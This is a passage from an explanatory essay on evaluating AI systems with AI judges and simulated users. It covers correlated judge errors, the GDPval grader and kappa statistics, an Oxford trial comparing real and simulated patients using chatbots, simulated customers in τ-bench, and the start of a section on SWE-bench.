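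Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. The models averaged 92 percent accuracy on a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a larger frontier panel raised its equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was still less accurate than the three-company panel, at 91.5 percent against 93.3, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker judges.

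Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, five votes from the same small model raised its accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

Some of the apparent errors that judges share may come from the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different type of automated judge tended to go wrong in the same places, and that more expensive versions did too. It lists overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data could not separate them. When nine judges unanimously contradict a narrow human majority, the label may be wrong. Label errors matter more for acceptance and outcome than for approval, since people can misjudge whether a contract will hold up but are seldom wrong about whether they like it.

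Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give two models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. In tests on 15 open models, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and the method could prove a rate of at least 11 percent.

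The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because it cannot distinguish consistent error from knowledge. It can therefore show that two judges are unreliable but never confirm the opposite. Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but barely changed how often they accepted the same false claim.

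A reference set can also share the judges' errors, for instance if AI systems helped write it. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) offers a way to estimate this contamination. The method assumes that the shared errors have a single common cause, but every real panel tested failed the check for that assumption.

### When the candidate contains the judge

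A judge and a candidate can also share errors because developers build the judge into the candidate. Laura Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* describes this in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Researchers once relied on human assessors to say which documents were relevant, but switched to AI judges after showing that they produced similar rankings of existing systems. Meanwhile, developers discovered that the same kind of judge makes a good component, which a system can use to reorder its search results or filter its training data before anyone evaluates it.

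Screening drafts with an AI judge does improve a candidate's work, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose 60 percent of a candidate's contract drafts are good and an AI judge is right about 85 percent of them, good or bad. The developer has the candidate submit each draft to this judge and write a new one whenever the judge rejects it. About 89 percent of the drafts that get through are good, a large gain for the bakery. But if the evaluator uses the same judge, the candidate scores 100 percent, and so does any rival built the same way. The verdict no longer varies, so its correlation with the lawyers' verdicts is zero and prediction-powered inference gains nothing from it. The judge can still tell good drafts from bad as well as before, but the candidate has already used its verdicts to select the drafts.

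Dietz draws a comparison with BM25, a classic formula for ranking documents by keywords. If evaluators declared BM25's top 20 results to be the relevant documents, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was the perfect search engine. The evaluator in Murty and colleagues' footnote is circular from the start because it is built from the model it grades, while Dietz's judge starts out independent and loses that independence as developers build it into their systems. The judge's past agreement with people was measured on systems that didn't contain such judges, so it is little evidence of how well the judge will assess systems that do.

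Using several judges, hiding the labels or varying the instructions gives limited protection, because developers can build the same measures into their systems. Dietz argues that evaluators need fresh human judgments on current systems in every round. People don't have to read every answer, though. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* and a guide for developers, *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, recommend that experts list the pieces of information a good answer to each question must contain, called nuggets, and that an AI system check which of them appear in each candidate's answer.

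For the bakery, a lawyer might list a remedy for late delivery, a limit on price rises and a named arbitrator. Checking a draft for these is much easier than writing the draft, so the theorem's condition may no longer hold. The same list works for every candidate, so people now decide what goes on the list instead of judging each output. A candidate that protects the bakery in a way the lawyer didn't think of would get no credit for it until a person revised the list.

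## Predicting what experts prefer: the GDPval grader

A list of required points works when an expert can say in advance what a good answer contains. For much professional work nobody has written such a list, and the usual test is to ask someone in the profession which of two pieces of work is better. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a large scale at OpenAI, then trained an AI system to predict the professionals' answers.

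GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. That work took about seven hours on average. In one task, shown on the *GDPval* poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii must turn notes and screenshots into an illustrated guide for reservations staff.

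OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. For these, professionals in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with the human's, without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person. In 2025 the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By the time of the ICLR poster, the top model had reached about 74 percent.

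A reliable AI judge would save a great deal of this labour, and not only in benchmarking. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, but an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review the result. If the expert asks for new attempts until one is good enough, the work gets done only 1.39 times faster than without AI. Put a perfect, instant judge into the same formula and the factor rises to about 35. (The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is generous on tasks the model finds hard.)

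OpenAI trained a grader, based on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, to compare two pieces of work as an industry expert would. It made the grader public so that people who can't afford a year of expert time can still run the test. The grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time.

The paper's appendix lists the grader's limitations. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. The grader has no internet access, so it can't assess a task that involves finding music online, and it can run only Python, which rules out three of the software tasks. It has trouble with sounds other than speech, and missing fonts can make a document look different to it than to a person. It also agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own answers.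 They still recommend human graders and don't consider the automated one "a full substitute".

### What 66 percent agreement can mean

Sixty-six percent sounds close to 71, but both figures compare a verdict with a single expert's verdict, which may itself be wrong. A simple model shows what they could imply about the grader. Suppose that there are only two possible verdicts, that the profession has a consensus about each pair, and that each expert departs from it independently with the same probability. Two experts agree when both match the consensus or both miss it. If an expert matches it with probability $p$, then

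$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.71$$

and $p$ is about 0.82. The grader matches the consensus with some other probability $g$, so its agreement with one expert is

$$pg+(1-p)(1-g)=0.66$$

which makes $g$ about 0.75. On these assumptions the grader is wrong about one pair in four and an expert about one in six.

Under the same model, even a grader that always matched the consensus would agree with a single expert only 82 percent of the time, because the expert would differ from the consensus the rest of the time. An AI judge can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), where experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time. Under the model, these rates imply that the judge matched the consensus about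 95 percent of the time. But with only ten pairs, the judge's agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent, which is compatible with anything from a poor judge to a perfect one.

Asking several experts also raises the standard an AI judge has to meet. If each expert matches the consensus 82 percent of the time, the majority of three matches it about 92 percent of the time. The GDPval grader performs almost as well as one expert, but much worse than the majority of three.

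Some of these assumptions are doubtful. GDPval allows ties, and the published rates include half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't. A grader that always answered "tie" would get half credit for every clear verdict and full credit for every tie, so if experts called ties a fifth of the time, it would score 60 percent. Experts' errors are probably not independent either. If they all overrate an attractive layout, they will agree more often than they would if they judged only the content, and a grader that has learned the same bias will seem more accurate than it is.

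The assumption of a consensus matters most. Experts might agree completely on some pairs and have no shared view on others. If they all agree on 42 percent of pairs and split evenly on the other 58 percent, two experts would still agree 71 percent of the time overall. The grader's 66 percent would then mean that it is right on 88 percent of the clear pairs, while the rest have no consensus for it to match. The published averages fit both this model and the first one. Collecting more verdicts on each pair could distinguish the two, because the second model predicts many pairs with unanimous experts and many with an even split.

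The previous section's formula for combining human and AI verdicts doesn't depend on a consensus. If wins and losses are equally common and there are no ties, an agreement rate of 66 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. Adding even unlimited grader verdicts to 100 expert verdicts would then give an estimate only about as precise as 111 expert verdicts alone. The grader is useful to someone who has no experts and can accept an unknown bias, but someone who wants an unbiased estimate of what experts prefer would still need almost as many expert verdicts as without it.

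Disagreement between people can also make a judge look better than it is. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work showing that when human raters are very uncertain, an AI judge's correlation with them may be artificially high. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes a similar problem in physics marking. AI judges ranked students' answers to structured questions with explicit criteria much as people did. On short essays, where human markers often disagreed, the AI judges could match the overall spread of human marks without telling stronger essays from weaker ones.

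Reviewers also disagree widely when marking German law exams. In *BenGER* (2026), the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average, and the AI judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of theirs. The paper also tested whether the judge GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a human reviewer, comparing it with the expert who had written the task. The judge passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by AI systems. The human sample was small, with five reviewers, but the result fits the premise about new kinds of output, and a developer who had checked the judge only on human work would have missed the failure.

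### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement rates also count agreement by chance, which is how the judge that passed drafts at random could agree with the lawyers so often. Suppose a lawyer and an AI judge each compare 100 pairs of contracts, one by a person and one by an AI system, and both prefer the person's contract 80 times. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both choose the person's contract in about 64 pairs (80 percent of 80) and both choose the AI system's in about 4. They would agree on 68 pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 84, they have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance:

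$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.84-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.5$$

In this formula, $p_o$ stands for how often the two really agree (84 percent here) and $p_e$ for how often unrelated verdicts would match (68 percent). Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both had preferred each side 50 times, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 84 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

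This matters for GDPval because chance agreement is higher on weak models. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in only 12.5 percent of comparisons, so if we ignore ties, a grader that always chose the human would agree with them 87.5 percent of the time and have a kappa of zero. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most, both with the grader and with each other, on the less capable models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. If the model and the human win equally often, again ignoring ties, the experts' 71 percent agreement becomes a kappa of 0.42 and the grader's 66 percent becomes 0.32. The grader therefore achieves about three quarters of the experts' agreement with each other when measured by kappa, compared with more than nine tenths when measured by raw agreement.

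OpenAI's researchers didn't report kappa because, they said, such statistics fit their ordered scale of win, tie and loss less directly. But Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle ordered scales. They audited 21 AI judges from nine providers, with about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people exceeded its kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and agreed with people 84.9 percent of the time.

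Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance explains only a small part of it. MT-Bench has three verdicts (the first answer, the second or a tie), and they put chance agreement at about a third. Correcting 84.9 percent for that gives a kappa of 0.77, a drop of about 8 points. A kappa of 0.51 would require chance agreement of 69 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so a judge that seldom recognises ties gets a much lower kappa with no change in raw agreement. On RewardBench, where each pair has one preferred and one rejected answer, the gap averaged only about 10 points, roughly what the correction for chance predicts.

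The audit's results still bear on GDPval. Judging two pieces of work includes saying when they are equally good, which the usual agreement figure leaves out. The audit also found that a newer model judged correctness far better than an older one but was hardly better at predicting people's preferences. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, raw agreement rose from 67 percent for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 96 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. On MT-Bench, whose labels are people's preferences, the same two models scored 83 and 85 percent. A likely reason is that the people who supplied the preferences disagreed with one another, which limits how well any judge can predict them. The audit doesn't report a kappa for human judges, so a model's kappa of 0.51 may be close to the best achievable or well short of it.

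Norman and colleagues also measured the effect of swapping the positions of the two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most consistent judge when given the same comparison again, yet it favoured one of the two positions about 69 percent of the time. They therefore recommend showing each pair in both orders and reporting kappa alongside raw agreement. They turned off or limited reasoning in several models to keep the comparison fair, so some judges might do better in ordinary use.

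### Whether expert preference measures usefulness

Even a grader that predicted experts' preferences perfectly would measure usefulness only as well as those preferences do. In GDPval, preference is closest to acceptance, but an expert can prefer the better of two unusable documents or reject one that would have been good enough to use. When other experts reviewed cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They called about 29 percent bad or catastrophic, and in 23 percent of the ratings they judged GPT-5's work better than the human's.

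Presentation affects the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while GPT-5 led on plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat formatting and strong visuals help a model win even when its content is no better. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a prompt that told it, among other things, to turn its documents into images and look at them. The prompt removed stray black squares that had affected more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. A client can reasonably reject a report covered in black squares, so some of this gain is real usefulness. But one overall preference doesn't show how much of a win came from the layout and how much from the analysis. The experts may also have recognised some of the models, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

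The tasks leave out much of what makes professional work hard. A GDPval request supplies the context at the start, and the model answers once, without being able to ask the client questions. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, removing hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models also seemed weaker in occupations where people have to infer what a client wants. A lawyer who met the bakery owner might discover that she cares more about keeping a good relationship with the mill than about penalties for late flour.

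GDPval also doesn't record whether anyone used the work or what happened afterwards. In the study of GPT-5's losses, experts who were asked to imagine real use judged about 3 percent of the losses catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The estimates of time and money saved leave out the harm from such mistakes. Measuring that harm would require a study in which people act on the advice, as in the medical trial in the next section.

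### Scoring the tasks without experts

Other researchers now run GDPval with AI judges instead of expert graders. *BRIDGE* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to score each piece of work from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 as success. The judge had no human expert's work for comparison, so the paper calls the scores at best a proxy for experts' preferences.

The most prominent version is GDPval-AA, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It compares the work of two AI systems and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The first version had one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 a panel of three judges replaced it, and systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the new scale placed human experts' work at about 1000 points. The current version instead fixes one AI model, DeepSeek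 V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and rates every other model relative to it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The judges are now GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and one of them decides each comparison. The rating method gives each judge a quality score, so less reliable judges count for less. But the company fits these scores to past GDPval-AA judgments made by AI judges. A judge whose verdicts follow the panel's general pattern will get a high score whether or not experts would agree with it, and no step in the grading procedure compares the panel with people. Using three companies' models reduces the effect of any one model's favouritism, but it doesn't remove shared errors, as Hossain and colleagues found with a similar panel.

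In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51 percent of direct comparisons. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain even if the judges are perfect. The judges may also consistently prefer something that experts don't care about, which the margin doesn't account for.

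Checking the panel against people would take far less work than having people do all the grading. About 350 expert comparisons would be enough to estimate the agreement rate to within plus or minus 5 percentage points. At a little over an hour each, they would take one person two or three months, compared with a year for every new model under OpenAI's original method. The check would need repeating as judges and candidates change.

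Some newer tests use human input to decide what to score. Artificial Analysis has removed GDPval-AA from its main index, which now includes AA-Briefcase, a test built from multi-week business projects. Its judges rate analysis and presentation separately, so a polished layout is less likely to hide weak reasoning. The company's legal test, built with the legal AI company Harvey, uses three AI judges and 44 to 90 criteria per task. Harvey found in studies of human preferences that invented facts weighed heavily when experts chose between two otherwise thorough answers, so the test now gives no credit to work containing even one serious invention, however many criteria it meets. An AI system looks for these inventions by comparing the work with the case documents. It doesn't check citations to statutes or case law, so a memo that reports every fact correctly but misstates the law would pass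 this check.

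## Real patients and simulated patients: the Oxford medical trial

A person with a bad headache who asks a chatbot for help has to describe the symptoms, make sense of the reply and decide what to do. An expert who grades only the chatbot's replies does not measure how well the person does any of this. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what people decided to do, in a trial with 1,298 participants in the UK. They then repeated the experiment with an AI system playing the patients, which directly tests whether an AI system can stand in for people in measuring how much another AI system helps them.

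Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios about conditions ranging from the common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on what the patient should do, using a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

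The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read up to two scenarios each, said which health service they needed and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

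Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows those results alongside the others. The figures for models alone and for simulated patients are averages over the three models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
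| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's 47 percent comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Bean and colleagues express the same difference as odds. The control group's odds of naming the condition were 1.76 times higher than those of people using the models. People using a language model were worse at naming the condition than people without one, and no better at choosing what to do.

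On its own, Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2 percent of cases, the best of the three models, but chose the right course of action in only 48.8 percent, the worst. GPT-4o scored 94.7 and 64.7 percent on the same tasks, and Command R+ scored 90.8 and 55.5 percent.

The drop from 94.9 percent for models alone to 34.5 percent for people using them may overstate the difference in accuracy. A response counted as right if it contained any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a longer list had a better chance. People who used a model listed 1.33 conditions on average, while a model answering alone could list several. The question about what to do allowed only one answer, and on that question models alone scored about 12 points higher than people using them.

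The models' exam scores would not have predicted their users' poor results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and the models usually reached the pass mark of about 60 percent. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got that scenario right. Users' approval was also misleading, because people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though GPT-4o had not improved their answers.

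### What went wrong in the conversations

Information was lost in both directions between users and the models. In conversation, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 percent of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0 percent and Command R+ in 73.2 percent, well below their rates when given the full scenario. Users then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

Users had some reason to be unsure, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0 percent of these were right. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7 percent were right, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

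Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how the model could reply. The models also made mistakes. Two began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

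Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* points out that the second answer might kill the patient. Bean and colleagues treat the two answers as an example of inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of a brain bleed. A good doctor would have asked the other participant how the headache began. An AI judge reading that participant's conversation would also have lacked this fact, and might well have found the advice reasonable.

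### Patients played by an AI system

A developer could try to catch such failures without recruiting anyone by having an AI system play the patient. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and consult one of the three models before answering the two questions. They ran every combination of scenario and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

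An evaluator who trusted these simulated conversations would have wrongly concluded that the models help people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, about 14 points more often than the human control group. Real people using the same models did so at least 12 points less often than that control group. The simulated patients also chose the right course of action about 14 points more often than the control group, while real people using the models showed no gain.

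The simulated patients chose the right course of action about as often as the models did alone, so the conversation doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy on that question. One likely reason is that GPT-4o could often work out what to do from the scenario by itself, because telling it to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training.

The simulation could still be useful if it predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this by regressing the human scores on the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated scores did not help predict the human ones. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01 for GPT-4o, −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Command R+. For choosing what to do, they were 0.33, 0.31 and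 0.20, and only GPT-4o's was clearly above zero.

Bean and colleagues call the simulated choices "only weakly predictive", which may be a little harsh. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never. With scores that extreme, a slope of 0.33 means that real people did roughly 33 percentage points better on the scenarios the simulated patients got right than on the ones they got wrong. That difference would help in deciding which scenarios to test on people first. However, the estimate comes from only ten scenarios, and the simulation did not reproduce how much real people differ when given the same symptoms.

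### Trials with newer models and other users

All three models date from 2024, and current models are much stronger and may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out symptoms they didn't have. A patient in real pain might describe it better than someone working from a script, or might panic and describe it worse. Several newer studies suggest that the gap can narrow, but they studied different users or made different comparisons than the Oxford trial did.

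Newer models don't necessarily give better advice, even when tested without a human user. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 models on 45 descriptions of symptoms. The best model chose the right level of care in 74 percent of cases, and the newer models showed no overall improvement.

Users with medical training gain a good deal from language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians improved from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Even so, the physicians had trouble telling good advice from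 bad. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92 percent of the time if it came without a supporting citation, but only 35 percent of the time if it came with one.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google trial in which 802 American adults used a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Flash to prepare for their own doctor's appointments. Some got a plain version, and others got one instructed to gather background, explain what to expect and draft questions for the doctor. Of those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8 percent felt prepared with the guided version and 57.0 percent with the plain one. Both versions used the same model, so how a chatbot conducts a conversation can matter to patients, as well as its knowledge.

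Everyone in the Google trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than a search engine. Reports on the appointments covered only 95 of the 866 conversations. Doctors who read a sample of the conversations also preferred the guided version, but their ratings had no significant correlation with the patients' own. The researchers tested for a correlation above 0.3, so a weaker link may exist. An AI judge that predicted the doctors' ratings perfectly might therefore be poor at predicting how prepared the patients felt.

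*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial listed as completed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, is closer to the Oxford design. It compares laypeople who use a language model with laypeople who use ordinary internet search. It is still an open question whether current models have closed the gap for untrained users.

### Simulated customers

Simulated users are also common outside medicine. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent handles requests from airline or online shop customers played by another AI system. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with a simulator.

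The simulators made the agent's job too easy. They tended to give all their details at once, and they seldom got cross when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o playing the customer was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent for people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Four small models trained to imitate people made the job too hard, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

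τ-bench also has a verification shortcut: a program compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and 33 percent of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. Some of these customers may have been wrong about what the agent had done, and later audits found errors in the benchmark itself. Still, the program and the customers were clearly measuring different things.

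A simulator can be nearly right on average and wrong about most kinds of task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks by how often the agent, GPT-4o, had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They took three tasks at each level from zero successes to five, so the simulated average was 50 percent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, but the simulated and real success rates at each level differed by an average of 15.1 points. The agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Chance probably explains part of the gap on the tasks with no simulated successes, since an agent with a true success rate of 20 percent fails five times in a row about a third of the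 time, but it is a poorer explanation for the gap on the tasks with three.

The error also varied with the customers' dialect. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who also had less success with the agent. The same agent's score on the full set of shop tasks rose from 67.0 to 75.9 percent when a different model played the customer.

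Participants in both τ-bench studies had assigned goals, so they couldn't change their minds partway through. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen stopped a sample of them at several points and had a language model write the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages. Among customers who never paid, 25.1 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. In one example, the real customer, a parent, wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. After a sales pitch, 75 percent of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45 percent of real ones. A developer who tested sales tactics this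 way would greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

Chen also told the simulator it could lose interest. The average error almost disappeared, but simulated buyers were now less keen than real ones, while simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen. Chen concludes that instructions can't fix the fault. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect simulator would show some of the same pattern. A real customer's next message reflects private facts, such as a tight budget, that also affect whether the customer eventually pays. A simulator given only a short profile and the conversation so far lacks those facts, so its buyers and non-buyers will resemble each other more than real ones do, though it could still be right about customers on average.

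### Building a better simulator, and checking it

The newest models give some support to the view that these are faults of early simulators and that better ones will close the gap. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position, and had current models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases. On a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4 percent of challenges and 23.6 percent of endorsements. Like real users, it pushed back more often after challenges, but its rates were at least twice theirs in both cases.

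Luna objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. GPT-4o may have had the same trouble playing patients who knew less than it did. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of objection closer to theirs but did not make it respond to being challenged. An AI system classified the messages behind these results, and Huang added no human labels. Huang also cites a more favourable 2026 experiment, in which simulated twins of real participants showed effects similar to those seen in the participants.

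To improve on this, developers need records of people pursuing their own goals, including people who gave up, and of what happened to them afterwards. Chen's sales data are one example. For medical advice, the equivalent would be conversations with patients whom doctors later diagnosed. The records have to cover different groups of users, and developers have to set some aside for testing, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. A description of how people behave doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings about real customers to a simulator's instructions, its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale, though this was a small test.

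Suppose someone builds a simulator that reproduces the Oxford results for all three models, and then wants to test a new model that asks twenty questions before it gives any advice. Patients may answer them all and get a better diagnosis, or they may quit after the fifth. Records of people using the older models can't show which would happen, so the simulator's success with those models is weak evidence that it would be right about the new one.

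The direct way to check the simulator on a new candidate is to have people use that candidate. Estimating their success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 responses, and those responses already measure the candidate without a simulator. A precise check therefore takes as much human effort as the simulator was meant to save.

Combining human and simulated responses, as in prediction-powered inference, doesn't help much either. Suppose people's success rates on ten scenarios are spread evenly from 10 to 60 percent and a simulator gets all ten rates exactly right. By the formula given earlier, combining 100 human responses with the simulator's predictions would give an estimate about as precise as 113 human responses alone. Most of the variation is between people who face the same scenario, so the simulator would have to predict which of them will succeed to further reduce the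 number of human responses needed.

Simulators are more useful for narrowing down a list of agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. A simulator that is too polite to every agent may still rank them correctly, unless one agent is especially good with rude customers.

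Evaluators can also reuse one set of control results for several chatbots, because how well people do with a search engine doesn't depend on which chatbot is being tested. The Oxford trial needed a control group to show that the models weren't helping, and no test of the models alone could have replaced it. Evaluators will need new control results when people's usual sources change, which may happen soon, since search engines now show AI overviews.

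## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software looks better suited to automatic evaluation than medical advice, because an evaluator can run a program and see what it does. Programmers often do this with automated tests, which are small programs that give another program an input and compare its output with the right one. If the bakery's ordering software should charge £6 for 12 rolls at 50p each, a test places that order and fails unless the total is £6. Once a person has decided what the total should be, a computer can check many versions of the software against it in seconds.

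Tests are a more limited verification shortcut than a proof checker because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. For example, software that charges correctly for 12 rolls may still crash when a customer orders none.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, used tests that programmers had already written for their own projects. Users of an open-source project report problems, called issues, in its public code repository. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the maintainers, who are responsible for the project's code, decide whether to merge it. Each SWE-bench problem is an issue from one of 12 Python projects. The candidate receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others check that existing features still work.

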